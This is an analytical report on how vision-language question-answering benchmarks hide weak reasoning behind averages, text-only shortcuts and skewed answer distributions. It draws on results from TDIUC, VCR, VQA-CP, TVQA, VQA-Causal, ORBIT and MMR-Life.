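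VQAv2 does not label causal questions, and its results have no separate score for them. The standard breakdown by answer type puts "why" questions under "other", a group that holds 49% of the dataset and includes questions about colours and the names of objects. If all the causal questions are in that group, they make up about 1.9% of it, so the "other" score hides them almost as well as the overall score does.

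A separate score for a question type is only as accurate as the labels used to select its questions. If a fifth of the questions labelled causal are really about something else, and a model scores 85% on those and 0% on the truly causal ones, its reported causal score would be 17% instead of 0%.

### TDIUC and its twelve types

Kafle and Kanan built the Task Driven Image Understanding Challenge (TDIUC) in 2017 so that researchers could score each question type separately. It has 1,654,167 questions about 167,437 pictures, and every question belongs to one of twelve types. Programs generated about 78% of the questions by filling in templates using existing annotations of the pictures, such as the outlines of objects. Most of the rest come from Visual Genome, another dataset of annotated pictures, and from the first version of VQA. Volunteers wrote 937 questions.

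The questions taken from VQA were limited to those with one- or two-word answers on which at least five annotators agreed. This made scoring more reliable, but it would also have excluded most "why" questions.

One of the twelve types is "absurd" questions, which ask about something that isn't in the picture. A program made them by listing the objects missing from a picture and taking up to three questions about those objects from elsewhere in the dataset. The correct answer is "does not apply". The same question can be genuine for one picture and absurd for another, so a model has to look at the picture to tell which.

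A model that saw only the question answered 96.71% of the absurd questions correctly, mostly because it always gave the most likely answer. When the same questions were genuine, it answered 6.77% correctly.

The table gives the size of each question type and the accuracy of two models that Kafle and Kanan trained on TDIUC. MLP is a plain neural network that takes a summary of the question and a summary of the picture side by side. MCB combines the two summaries so that every part of one can interact with every part of the other.

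| Type | Example | Questions | MLP | MCB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object presence | Is there a cat in the image? | 657,134 | 92.33% | 91.84% |
| Absurd | Any question about a missing object | 366,654 | 95.96% | 83.44% |
| Colour | What color is the man's tie? | 195,564 | 53.64% | 56.93% |
| Counting | How many horses are there? | 164,762 | 51.12% | 50.29% |
| Kind of object | What kind of furniture is in the picture? | 93,555 | 80.55% | 84.63% |
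| Scene | What room is this? | 66,706 | 91.45% | 92.04% |
| Position | What is to the left of the man on the sofa? | 38,326 | 21.87% | 33.34% |
| Sport | What are they playing? | 31,644 | 90.24% | 92.47% |
| Other attributes | What shape is the clock? | 28,676 | 41.79% | 53.24% |
| Activity | What is the girl doing? | 8,530 | 39.22% | 51.42% |
| Sentiment | How is she feeling? | 2,095 | 58.33% | 65.46% |
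| Use of objects | What object can be used to break glass? | 521 | 13.45% | 33.92% |

MCB is better than MLP on nine of the twelve question types, but MLP has the higher simple accuracy (the average over all questions), at 81.07% to 79.20%. MLP is better on object presence, absurd questions and counting, which are three of the four largest types. Absurd questions alone account for its overall lead, because they make up 22% of the questions and MLP's 12.5-point advantage on them adds about 2.8 points to that lead, which is only 1.87 points in total.

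### Mean-per-type accuracy

Kafle and Kanan proposed averaging over types instead of questions. With K types, their two versions are:

arithmetic mean-per-type = (a₁ + a₂ + ... + a_K) / K

harmonic mean-per-type = K / (1/a₁ + 1/a₂ + ... + 1/a_K)

The arithmetic mean of per-type accuracies gives every question type the same weight, however many questions it has. The harmonic mean is also lower when results are uneven, because a low accuracy adds a large term to its denominator. For two types at 90% and 10%, the arithmetic mean is 50% and the harmonic mean is 18%. A model that scores zero on any type has a harmonic mean of zero.

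| Average | MLP | MCB |
|---|---|---|
| Simple accuracy | 81.07% | 79.20% |
| Arithmetic mean-per-type | 60.87% | 65.75% |
| Harmonic mean-per-type | 42.80% | 58.03% |

MCB scores 5 points higher than MLP on the arithmetic mean and 15 points higher on the harmonic mean. MLP's low scores on its weakest question types, position and the use of objects, pull its harmonic mean down.

The average for a single question type can also hide poor performance on rare answers. "Two" is the answer to more than 35% of TDIUC's counting questions. Kafle and Kanan therefore also calculated a normalised score, which averages over the distinct answers within each type before averaging over the types. On scene questions, where five answers cover more than 80% of the questions, one of their best models, a version of MCB that can focus on parts of the picture, scored 93.06% before normalisation and 38.53% after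 it. On sports questions, where the twelve possible answers are more evenly spread, its score fell only from 92.77% to 75.38%.

They then tested whether rare answers are harder or whether models neglect them. They trained MCB once on all of TDIUC and once on only the questions whose answers occur fewer than 1,000 times, then tested both on questions with rare answers. Accuracy on colour questions was 6.83% after full training and 84.34% after restricted training, and accuracy on counting questions rose from 4.87% to 29.83%.

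Kafle and Kanan conclude that MCB can learn rare answers but favours common ones, which raise simple accuracy more. The comparison gives the restricted version an advantage, because it never learned the common answers and so couldn't choose them by mistake. Even so, a colour score of 6.83% in a model that can reach 84% shows how much training for average accuracy can reduce performance on rare cases.

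### Newer models on TDIUC and TallyQA

Lu, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) returned to TDIUC in *Revisiting Multi-Modal LLM Evaluation* because developers were still testing vision-language models on VQAv2 and other early datasets that don't sort questions by skill. They tested models released in 2023 and 2024, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and two openly available LLaVA models. These models are well behind the best current systems, so the figures are more useful for showing what an average hides than for judging what models can do now.

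| | GPT-4o | LLaVA (13B) | LLaVA-OneVision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 37.46% | 39.41% | 53.91% |
| Counting | 56.14% | 53.27% | 62.68% |
| Object presence | 77.81% | 90.57% | 61.94% |
| Kind of object | 69.30% | 75.29% | 90.74% |
| Scene | 67.67% | 76.57% | 79.93% |
| Sport | 81.27% | 89.84% | 89.64% |
| Simple accuracy | 78.30% | 79.07% | 69.75% |
| Arithmetic mean-per-type | 67.12% | 72.73% | 73.23% |

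All three models did much worse on position questions than on questions about scenes or kinds of object. GPT-4o got more than 60% of the position questions wrong but still had a simple accuracy of 78.30%. Because these questions make up only 2.3% of TDIUC, answering every one correctly would have raised its overall score by only about 1.4 points.

Some of the errors may come from the answer key. A picture can have several things to the left of a sofa, and a model that names one that isn't in the key gets no credit. Kafle and Kanan limited this ambiguity by generating position questions only for objects at a similar height that didn't overlap much, but they didn't measure how much remained.

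The ranking of the two LLaVA models depends on which average is used. LLaVA (13B) leads LLaVA-OneVision by more than nine points on simple accuracy but trails it by half a point on the mean-per-type. Object presence explains the difference. It makes up 40% of the questions, and LLaVA-OneVision scored close to the 50% that a model would get by always answering "yes", 29 points below LLaVA (13B). LLaVA-OneVision was the best of the three models at naming objects, but Lu and colleagues don't explain why it did so badly at deciding whether an object was there.

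An average can also hide a difference within one question type. TallyQA, a dataset of counting questions, separates simple ones such as "How many giraffes are there?" from complex ones such as "How many giraffes are sitting down?", where the model has to find the giraffes and check each one's posture. LLaVA-OneVision, whose training included TallyQA, scored 83.7% on the simple questions and 73.0% on the complex ones. GPT-4o scored 81.5% and 71.7%, and BLIP2, an older model, scored 64.3% and 27.5%.

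On a counting test with 95 simple questions for every 5 complex ones, GPT-4o would score about 81.0%, almost the same as on simple questions alone. BLIP2 would score about 62.5%, less than two points below its score on simple questions, even though it does much worse on complex ones.

Even the complex score averages over groups of unequal size, because small numbers are far more common answers than large ones. When Lu and colleagues grouped the questions by correct answer (0, 1, 2, 3, and 4 or more) and averaged the groups' accuracies, GPT-4o's complex score dropped from 71.7% to 56.9%. Models' accuracy fell below 30% when the correct count was four or more.

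### Choosing the weights

Kafle and Kanan defend weighting question types equally. They argue that visual question answering should produce systems with many abilities, and that an average dominated by one ability can't show whether a system has the others. They note that image recognition had the same problem. In Caltech-101, a collection of pictures sorted into categories, faces and planes were among the easiest categories and had the most test pictures, so researchers scored each category separately and averaged the scores.

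Equal weights are also a choice, and they depend on how someone divided the questions into types. On the eleven types other than object presence, weighted equally, LLaVA (13B) averages 71.1% and LLaVA-OneVision 74.3%. The two models tie when object presence gets about 10% of the total weight, and LLaVA (13B) leads above that. Equal weights across all twelve types give object presence 8.3%, which puts LLaVA-OneVision just ahead.

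If TDIUC had split object presence into two types, one for animals and one for everything else, the two together would have had 15% of the weight. Assuming each model did equally well on both types, LLaVA (13B) would then have led by 74.1% to 72.4%, with the same models and questions.

Weighting question types equally also magnifies the effect of chance in small types. One question about the use of objects counts about 1,260 times as much as one about object presence. TDIUC's test portion has 171 questions about the use of objects, of which MCB answered 58 correctly and MLP 23. This 35-answer difference changes simple accuracy by less than 0.01 points, but it accounts for 1.7 points of MCB's 4.9-point lead on the arithmetic mean and about 8 points of its 15-point lead on the harmonic mean.

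Small differences in mean-per-type accuracy may therefore not be meaningful. Kafle and Kanan report that RAU, a model that works through a question in several passes, beat the attention version of MCB on simple accuracy (84.26% to 81.86%) but scored slightly lower on the arithmetic mean-per-type (67.81% to 67.90%). RAU would have closed that gap by correctly answering two or three more questions about the use of objects.

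Weighting question types equally also increases the effect of a faulty answer key. If VQAv2's "why" questions counted as much as its "how many" questions, a system that explains as well as a person would lose a large part of its average score, much of it probably because exact matching rejects correct answers worded differently from the key.

The objection is sound, but it doesn't justify simple accuracy, whose weights depend on which questions people happened to write. Weights can instead be chosen for a purpose. For example, someone choosing a model to answer blind users' questions would give yes/no questions little weight, since they are rare in VizWiz. Readers can calculate that weighted score if a paper reports the accuracy and number of questions for each type, but not from the headline score alone.

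Reweighting question types can't make up for a type that is missing. TDIUC has no type for questions about causes, the order of events or hypothetical situations, so these questions have zero weight in both its arithmetic and harmonic means.

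## Reasoning questions that can be answered without reasoning

A separate causal score, even over thousands of questions, measures causal reasoning only if models can't get the answers right some other way. Some questions allow shortcuts, which are ways to reach the right answer without the reasoning the question was meant to test. The number of causal questions is therefore only an upper limit on how many test causal reasoning, and the actual number may be much smaller.

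### What recognition can answer in VCR

VCR (Visual Commonsense Reasoning) has 290,000 multiple-choice questions about film stills, some of them from LSMDC's clips. It seems to supply the causal questions that are scarce in VQAv2. Weng and colleagues classed 9,401 of VCR's 26,534 validation questions, or 35.43%, as causal. *From Recognition to Cognition* (2018), the paper that introduced VCR, similarly estimates that 38% of the questions ask for an explanation with "why" or "how".

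Weng and colleagues then drew 100 of the causal questions at random and checked them by hand. For 46 of them, recognising the objects or activities in the picture was enough to pick the right option. Their example asks why a person is holding on to a rope. It has four options:

1. The person is climbing over the boat. The picture shows nobody climbing over anything, so a model that recognises activities can drop this one.
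2. The person is trying to tie the rope to something. The person isn't tying it.
3. The rope helps the person get across the train tracks. There are no train tracks in the picture.
4. The person is holding on to keep from being washed away. This is the correct answer and the only option left.

A model that reaches the answer by elimination never has to consider what would happen if the person let go. The second step is less clear-cut than the others because "trying to tie" describes an intention, and another annotator might say that ruling it out takes some reasoning.

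The way VCR's makers produced the wrong options probably contributes to the problem. They reused correct answers to other questions, choosing them with a score for each pair of question i and borrowed answer j:

score = log P(answer j is relevant to question i) + λ log(1 − P(answer j means the same as the correct answer))

The weight λ controls the trade-off between making the wrong options sound relevant and making them clearly wrong. Each answer appears once as the correct option and three times as a wrong one, so its wording alone doesn't show whether it is correct. A language model that saw only the options scored 27.6%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. But the two models that supplied the probabilities compared only text, so they couldn't check whether an answer taken from another question mentioned things missing from the picture.

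If 46% of the causal questions have a recognition shortcut, 54% remain:

35.43% × 0.54 ≈ 19.1% of the validation set, or about 5,100 questions

With a sample of 100, the 95% confidence interval for the 54% is about 44% to 64%, which puts the remaining share between 15.7% and 22.6%. That share is still an upper limit, because the check covered recognition shortcuts but not questions that a model can answer from the text. The estimate also depends on the 100 questions having come from the causal group. The paper's detailed account describes them that way, but its introduction calls them random VCR questions.

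A model that recognised everything and understood no causes would do well on these questions. It would get the 46% right and a quarter of the rest by guessing:

0.46 + 0.54 × 0.25 ≈ 59.5%

The best model in the 2018 paper scored 63.8% on the whole validation set, which mixes causal and other questions. People scored about 91% on the test set.

### Blind baselines

A blind baseline is a model that answers without the image or video. Its score shows how many points a model can get from the text alone, and the gap between that score and the score of a similar model given the image or video shows how much the visual input adds.

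Early VQA models could learn many patterns from the text. Goyal and colleagues report that in the first version of VQA, "tennis" was the right answer to 41% of the questions beginning "What sport is", and "2" to 39% of those beginning "How many". Answering "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a" scored 87%.

VQAv2's paired pictures weakened these patterns, but its training and test questions still had similar answers. Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017) made the answers differ in VQA-CP ("changing priors"), a version of the dataset introduced in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*. They pooled the labelled questions and grouped those with the same opening words and the same answer, so that "What color is the" questions answered "white" formed one group and those answered "black" another. They then put each group entirely into training or entirely into the test, which ended up with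 about a third of the data. A model that learns in training to answer "white" to "What color is the" questions will be wrong whenever it does so in the test.

The table gives VQA accuracy. The second row is a basic network without the picture, and the third is the same network with it. The MCB model also appeared in the TDIUC results.

| Model | VQA v1 | VQAv2 | VQA-CP v1 | VQA-CP v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
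| Most common answer for the opening words | 35.13% | 32.06% | 8.39% | 8.76% |
| Question only | 48.23% | 43.01% | 20.16% | 15.95% |
| Question and picture | 54.40% | 51.61% | 23.51% | 19.73% |
| MCB, question and picture | 60.97% | 59.71% | 34.39% | 36.33% |

On the first version of VQA, adding the image raised the basic network's accuracy by only six points. On VQAv2 it raised accuracy by almost nine, and MCB's lead over the question-only model grew from 12.7 to 16.7 points. Pairing each question with similar images that have different answers therefore helped, though a question-only model could still score 43%.

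MCB's accuracy fell from 59.71% on VQAv2 to 36.33% on VQA-CP v2, which shows that it relied heavily on the usual answers. This doesn't mean that 23 points of its VQAv2 score came from guessing, because VQA-CP v2 makes learned guesses less accurate than random ones. The blind model scored 35.09% on its yes/no questions, where random guessing would score about 50%.

### "Why" questions about films and television

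The VQA baselines split results by answer type, so they don't show whether reasoning questions are easier or harder than others to answer without the image. In *What Gives the Answer Away?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2020) looked at this for two sets of five-option video questions, MovieQA and TVQA. TVQA has 152,545 questions about clips from six television series. The researchers trained RoBERTa, a language model, to rate each option without video or subtitles.

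| Input | MovieQA | TVQA |
|---|---|---|
| None (guessing) | 20% | 20% |
| Options only | 34.16% | 46.58% |
| Question and options | 37.33% | 48.91% |
| Best system with video and subtitles | 48.87% | 72.41% |

The blind model did best on the questions that seem to need the most reasoning. On MovieQA, its accuracy on "why" and "how" questions was more than 10 points higher than on "what", "who" and "where" questions. On TVQA, "why" questions were the easiest to guess and "who" questions were hard. This is probably because the answer to a "why" question has to be a plausible reason, whereas almost any character's name fits a "who" question.

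People show the same pattern with photographs. In *Visual7W* (Zhu, Groth and colleagues, 2015), people who chose among four answers without seeing the picture got 43.9% of "why" questions right, compared with 35.3% of all questions. An auditor who counts "why" questions as evidence of reasoning may therefore be counting the questions that are easiest to answer without the picture.

Some of the clues come from the habits of individual question writers. Yang, Zhu and colleagues took the questions of ten TVQA writers and, for each writer, trained the model on the other nine and tested it on that one. Accuracy was 50.59% when all ten writers appeared in both training and test. It was between 1.7 and 20.6 points lower for nine of the ten writers when the model had not trained on their questions.

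They also trained on one dataset and tested on the other, and concluded that the tricks didn't transfer, but their results show partial transfer. The model trained on TVQA scored 33.45% on MovieQA, only four points below the one trained on MovieQA. The model trained on MovieQA scored 31.18% on TVQA, against 48.91% for the one trained on TVQA. Both cross-dataset scores are well above the 20% expected from guessing, so the models had learned something general as well as habits peculiar to each dataset.

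Jasani, Girdhar and Ramanan (2019), in *Are we asking the right questions in MovieQA?*, point out that workers wrote MovieQA's questions from Wikipedia plot summaries without watching the films. Jasani et al. answered about half of the questions by comparing the words in each question with the words in each option, using word representations trained on summaries of the same films. Representations trained on news text scored 20.31%, no better than chance, so nearly all of the gain came from knowing the plots. A leading MovieQA system that used the plot-trained representations scored 48.87% with subtitles and video and 50.00% with neither.

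### Swapping one input

A blind test leaves one input out. Madaan, Muhunthan and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal Data Spectrum*, replaced an input with one from another question instead, because a blank picture is unlike anything models normally receive and may make them behave unpredictably. They ran four conditions on 23 multiple-choice benchmarks:

- the right question with the right picture
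- the right question with a random picture ("text only")
- the right picture with a random question ("image only")
- a random question with a random picture

The benchmarks include GQA and VizWiz but not VQAv2, OK-VQA or LSMDC. The main results come from a majority vote among three versions of Cambrian-1, an open model, with 8, 13 and 34 billion parameters. Four of the benchmarks show how much the results can vary. POPE has questions about whether an object is in a picture, MMMU has university exam questions, AI2D has questions about school science diagrams, and MMBench covers 20 general abilities (the figures are for its Chinese version).

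| Benchmark | Both right | Text only | Image only | Both random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPE | 90% | 56% | 50% | 50% |
| MMMU | 45% | 38% | 31% | 27% |
| AI2D | 77% | 61% | 30% | 26% |
| MMBench | 80% | 34% | 70% | 28% |

Giving the models the right picture raised their MMMU scores by only seven points. MMBench has the opposite problem, because the models scored 70% even when given the wrong question, presumably by choosing the option that best fitted the picture. This resembles the shortcut in the rope question, and a blind baseline can't detect it because it removes the picture.

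Only four of the 23 benchmarks needed both inputs: POPE, MME, V* and a set of questions about COCO photographs. In POPE and MME, questions about the same picture have opposite answers, so a model that ignores the question gets half of them wrong.

Even the COCO set looked worse when Madaan and colleagues split it by question type. On questions about relative location, models scored 88% with the right picture, 54% with a random picture and 32% with both inputs random. The 54% suggests that models can answer some of these questions from the text alone, but only if the questions have more than two options, because guessing between two would score 50%.

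Newer models showed similar patterns. Although GQA was designed to test multi-step reasoning, Qwen3-VL, from late 2025, scored 28% on it with a random picture, compared with 61% with the right one. The model scored 88% on MMBench with the right question and 75% with the wrong one.

These results show which questions can be answered from the text alone, but not whether a model still uses the image when given the correct one.

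### Scores without the image in 2025 and 2026

Stronger language models can answer more visual questions without seeing the image or video. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, report that GPT-4o, with no visual input, correctly answered 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions, 46.6% of those in VideoMME (a video benchmark) and 44.8% of those in CV-Bench (a test of counting, depth and spatial relations).

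They also tested how much a model could learn from patterns in a benchmark's questions. They split the test set into five parts, trained a text-only model on the questions and answers in four of them, and scored it on the fifth, repeating this until every question had a score. On VSI-Bench, a test of spatial reasoning in video, this training raised the text-only score from 24.7% to 42.7%. More than half of the benchmark's counting questions have the answer "2". On MMMU the same training made almost no difference, so the text-only models' success there must come mostly from what they already knew.

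Patterns like VSI-Bench's can make ordinary training look like progress in reasoning. Brown and colleagues trained a video model on 10,000 questions that used VSI-Bench's templates but different scenes. The model's score rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 points without it.

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested four models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on six benchmarks. Without images, the models kept 70% to 80% of their normal accuracy on average, and they often described the missing images in detail as if they had seen them. GPT-5.1 did worse when told there was no image and asked to guess, so a test that gives this instruction can underestimate how many questions can be answered without the image.

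The 70% to 80% includes lucky guesses. On MicroVQA, a set of microscopy questions with five options, GPT-5.1 scored 61.5% with the images and 43.8% without them, so it kept 71% of its accuracy. Random guessing would score 20%, and subtracting that from both scores lowers the share kept to 57%.

Luck also affects the cleaning method that Asadi and colleagues propose, which removes every question that any of the tested models answers correctly without the image. With three models, this removed 77% of MicroVQA. If three models guessed independently among five options, the method would remove about 49% of questions (1 − 0.8³) even from a benchmark with no shortcuts. GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the remaining questions, below the 20% expected by chance, which suggests that the filter had also removed its lucky guesses.

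By October 2026, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues had found in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* that for 46.1% of their questions, at least one of five commercial models could answer correctly without the image. The questions covered ten domains, from chest X-rays to scanned documents, and the gain from the image ranged from 1.2 to 77.3 points across domains.

Ahmed and colleagues also explain why training doesn't remove the habit. The standard loss rewards a model for giving the reference answer a high probability. The best model that ignores the image has a loss only slightly worse than the best model that uses it, and the difference is

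H(answer | question) − H(answer | question, image)

Here H is the entropy of the answer, given the information available to the model. Suppose the answer to a question about a banana's colour is "yellow" 95% of the time and "green" otherwise, and the picture always shows which is correct. A model that ignores the picture then loses 0.29 bits of information, compared with 1 bit if the two answers were equally common. The loss is smaller when the answer is easier to predict from the question alone.

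At least one recent benchmark is harder to answer without the image. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) generated its questions from the images, and removing the image lowered open models' scores by 34 to 61 points on the easiest version of the questions. It didn't test the strongest commercial models without images, so the drop for those is unknown.

### Is background knowledge a shortcut?

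People often use background knowledge to answer questions about pictures. Agrawal and colleagues gave the example of a fire hydrant, whose colour most people can guess without looking. OK-VQA's questions are designed to require outside knowledge. One could argue that a model that knows why people hold umbrellas has learned something useful, and that a benchmark shouldn't penalize it for that.

A model can answer a question without seeing the image in two ways, which *Chimera* (2025) separates: recalling facts and exploiting surface patterns in the wording. Knowing that umbrellas keep off rain helps with any picture, but knowing that the answer is usually "2" helps only on a particular test. The overlap between OK-VQA's training and test answers mostly gives models this second, test-specific kind of help.

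Models that answer visual questions without the image often score higher than knowledge alone can explain. In *Ask Your Neurons* (2016), people who answered questions about indoor scenes without seeing them got 7.86% right, while a question-only model got 17.15%, although many of its answers resembled ordinary common sense. Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on the questions in a chest X-ray benchmark, and it beat radiologists who had the images by more than 10 points on average. A model that small doesn't hold more medical knowledge than a radiologist, so the wording of the questions must have given answers away.

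Even correct knowledge is a problem when a model uses it instead of the picture. *VLind-Bench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested this with generated images that contradict common sense, such as the Statue of Liberty holding a sword. A model first had to identify a torch as what the statue normally holds, recognise the statue in the picture, and accept the sword when a written description mentioned it. It then had to judge from the picture alone what the statue was holding. A model that passed the first three stages and failed the last had the relevant knowledge and could recognise the statue, but didn't use the picture to answer. All the models tested except GPT-4o relied too much on prior knowledge.

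Using knowledge instead of the image is a shortcut if the score is meant to show that a model can work out causes from what it sees. A question the model can answer without the image is no evidence of that ability, even if the model reasoned well about the text. A model that says "rain" when asked why a woman is holding an umbrella might say the same if she were on a sunny beach. If the claim is only that the model usually answers everyday questions correctly, it doesn't matter where the answers come from.

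## How models do on the kinds of reasoning that are rare

A gap in a dataset's coverage does little harm if models answer the missing kinds of question as well as the common ones. Several groups have built tests to check this. Older models did badly on most of these tests. Models from 2026 do much better on some of them, but there seem to be no recent scores for other kinds of reasoning.

### Telling cause from effect

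To build a causal test that a model couldn't pass by recognising objects and activities, Weng and colleagues took the "why" questions from VQAv2's validation set. They had GPT-4-turbo, a language model, turn each question and its answers into two captions that differ only in the direction of cause. For the umbrella question, the true caption says that the rain causes the woman to hold an umbrella, and the reversed one says that her umbrella causes the rain. Both mention the same woman, umbrella and rain. A model passes if it rates the true caption above the reversed one, so guessing would score 50%.

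The resulting test, VQA-Causal, has 1,947 pictures, each with one pair of captions for each of 12 causal phrases. Seven phrases, such as "is due to" and "because", put the effect first, and the other five, such as "lead to" and "result in", put the cause first. The same procedure turned VCR's "why" questions into VCR-Causal, which has 3,511 pictures.

People scored 99.2% on VQA-Causal and 98.2% on VCR-Causal. Of the 14 models, 12 scored between 48.5% and 53.2% on VQA-Causal. The best model, LLaVA-1.6, scored 58.1% on VQA-Causal and 57.2% on VCR-Causal.

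Weng and colleagues then tested whether the models could recognize what was in the pictures. They gave each VQA-Causal picture four captions, two true and two with a changed object or activity. A model passed only if it rated both true captions above the two altered ones, which would happen one time in six by chance. Nine models scored between 71.9% and 95.5%, so poor recognition doesn't explain their failure on causal reasoning.

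This control was easier than the causal test partly because the false captions could also change the verb, the colours or the weather. It also left out the models that write text, such as LLaVA and Qwen3-VL, so poor recognition could still explain their results.

### Why a score near 50% isn't always guessing

The scores for each phrase don't look like the result of guessing. The table shows averages calculated from the published VQA-Causal score for each phrase. The first three models rate how well a caption matches a picture, and the other two write text.

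| Model | Seven effect-first phrases | Five cause-first phrases | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 58.1% | 42.5% | 51.6% |
| NegCLIP | 64.8% | 31.4% | 50.9% |
| FLAVA | 40.9% | 59.2% | 48.5% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 66.5% | 46.4% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-VL | 50.0% | 30.9% | 42.0% |

The true caption names the effect first when the phrase is one like "is due to", and the cause first when it is one like "lead to". NegCLIP chose the effect-first caption about 65% of the time with the first group of phrases and about 69% of the time with the second. FLAVA chose the cause-first caption 59% of the time with both groups. The causal phrase made almost no difference to either model's choices, so each model was right about half the time.

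Seven of the 12 phrases put the effect first, so a model that always chose the caption starting with the effect would score 58.3% without understanding causes. No model beat this baseline, which is fairer than 50%.

Qwen3-VL, the newest model in the test, scored 42.0% on VQA-Causal and 43.7% on VCR-Causal. With 1,947 pictures the sampling margin is about two points, so bad luck can't account for a score this far below 50%. The scoring method may. For models that write text, Weng and colleagues asked about each caption separately, in a yes/no question on whether it gave the proper causal relationship. They then compared probabilities:

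- The model passes if "yes" is more probable for the true caption than for the reversed one.
- If it answers "no" to both, it passes if "no" is less probable for the true caption.

A model that gives "yes" a 90% probability for the true caption and 92% for the reversed one therefore fails, although it answers "yes" to both. Anything that shifts these probabilities can decide the result, including awkward grammar, which is common in the captions. One of the 12 phrases is "bring about to", and the example sentence in the instructions to GPT-4-turbo was "There is water on the ground is due to it rained." If awkward wording lowers the probability of "yes" more often for true captions, a model will score below chance.

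The published tables don't show how often a model answered "yes" to the true caption and "no" to the reversed one. That figure would distinguish mistakes about causes from sensitivity to wording. Reading off probabilities also prevents a model from reasoning in writing before it answers.

VQA-Causal is also a questionable test of vision, because people know without a picture that umbrellas don't cause rain. Weng and colleagues included Vicuna, a language model that takes no image input, to check that text alone wasn't enough. It scored 50.9% on VQA-Causal and 56.0% on VCR-Causal, where only LLaVA-1.6 did better. But the Vicuna they used is a small model from 2023, and a stronger language model might get most pairs right without the images. In that case, a high score on VQA-Causal would be weak evidence of visual reasoning.

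### Position, number, negation and time

Kamath and colleagues, who counted four kinds of language in training text, also tested models on the same four. In each test the model has to find the caption that fits a picture:

- Spatial: one household object is on, under, left of or right of another (412 pictures, 25% by guessing).
- Counting: the caption gives a number from two to ten (507 pictures, 11.1% by guessing).
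- Negation: four captions each say what an object is not, and only one is true (800 pictures, 25% by guessing).
- Temporal: the picture shows a moment either before or after an event (200 pictures, 50% by guessing).

People scored 100% on all four. The models in the table date from 2024 or earlier.

| Model | Spatial | Counting | Negation | Temporal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-H/14 | 26.0% | 60.0% | 13.2% | 59.0% |
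| LLaVA-1.5 (13B) | 61.7% | 48.9% | 28.4% | 74.5% |
| Molmo 7B-D | 87.6% | 83.8% | 41.3% | 80.5% |
| Qwen2-VL (7B) | 98.3% | 85.8% | 56.1% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4o | 91.5% | 90.9% | 22.2% | 95.0% |
| o1 | 97.6% | 88.2% | 64.7% | 97.0% |

CLIP also scores well below chance on negation, at 13.2%, and here the cause is known. The three false captions deny attributes that the object has. A photo of a red car might come with "a photo of a car that is not red", and a model that ignores "not" will score that caption as a good match. Kamath and colleagues found that CLIP's negation score was roughly 100 minus its score for recognising attributes. The 22.2% score may have a similar cause, but they didn't check this for GPT-4o.

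Negation was the hardest of the four tests for the strongest models. OpenAI's o1 scored highest of any model but still got more than a third of the questions wrong.

Spatial scores were already near the ceiling in 2024 on an easy test with two objects, no clutter and four possible relations. GPT-4o scored 91.5% on this test but only 37.46% on TDIUC's position questions, which ask a model to name an object in a busy photograph. Both tasks are called "spatial reasoning", but a score on one doesn't measure performance on the other. On the easy test, models made more errors with left and right than with on and under.

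### Questions with an "if" clause

C-VQA adds hypothetical conditions to VQAv2 questions. Its results are for models from 2023, so they are now of historical interest. *What If the TV Was Off?* reports accuracy with and without the condition for three groups of questions. Direct number questions add or remove objects ("if two were added"). Indirect number questions need a further step, such as working out that switching off a television removes the cat on its screen. The third group has yes/no answers.

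| Model | Direct number | Indirect number | Yes/no |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 (13B) | 62.0 → 41.0% | 66.4 → 41.2% | 88.0 → 60.7% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 65.1 → 30.7% | 69.2 → 29.4% | 88.1 → 49.3% |
| GPT-4V, on a tenth of the questions | 50.4 → 14.6% | 56.8 → 40.7% | 65.9 → 48.0% |

For the yes/no group, ChatGPT reversed the original answer and wrote a condition to fit. A model that ignores the "if" clause and answers the original question will therefore usually be wrong. ViperGPT, which answers by writing short programs that call vision tools, fell from 95.0% to 28.2%. Since 55.1% of the new answers are "no", always answering "no" would have scored higher than both Qwen-VL-Chat and GPT-4V.

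GPT-4V's result on direct number questions is hard to trust. It was tested on only about 115 of them, and it did much better at working out what a switched-off television would hide, which is harder than adding or removing two objects. It may have lost points because of the form of its answers.

*ORBIT* (Kolari, Khojasteh and colleagues, 2025) separates hypothetical questions from simpler ones about the same pictures. It has 1,080 counting questions on 360 pictures, and each picture has one question at each of three levels. A recognition question might ask how many mammals are visible. An inference question asks about use or relations, such as how many things are means of transport. A counterfactual question asks how many objects would remain after some change.

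Qwen2.5-VL 32B, the best of 12 models, scored 39.9%, while two people averaged 73.9% on a sample of 90 questions. The human score reflects how noisy the answer key is. When a second annotator answered every question during construction, only 70% of the answers matched.

| Level | Average of 12 models | Two people |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | 29.3% | 70.0% |
| Inference | 31.0% | 78.3% |
| Counterfactual | 24.2% | 73.3% |

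On ORBIT, models lost five to seven points on counterfactual questions, but they were already 40 points behind people on recognition. Most of the gap between models and people therefore comes from counting things in the picture. The best model's accuracy rose to 72.8% when answers that were off by one counted as correct. Almost all the models were small and openly available, and GPT-4o mini was the only commercial one.

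### Seven reasoning types in MMR-Life

*MMR-Life* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is a broader test, with 2,646 five-option multiple-choice questions covering seven types of reasoning. Each question comes with several pictures, seven on average. "Abductive" questions ask for the most likely explanation of an event, which this report has so far counted as causal reasoning, while "causal" questions ask for the effect of a given cause.

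| Type | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abductive | 53.8% | 54.4% | 79.8% |
| Analogical | 78.9% | 73.8% | 57.7% |
| Causal | 41.1% | 37.0% | 75.0% |
| Deductive | 80.1% | 79.4% | 70.6% |
| Inductive | 78.3% | 73.7% | 63.4% |
| Spatial | 17.3% | 25.1% | 79.8% |
| Temporal | 41.7% | 35.8% | 79.8% |

Both models beat people at applying rules, finding patterns and drawing analogies. They did far worse than people at reasoning about causes, space and time, the kinds of reasoning that the older datasets lack. GPT-5's spatial score was no better than the 20% expected from guessing.

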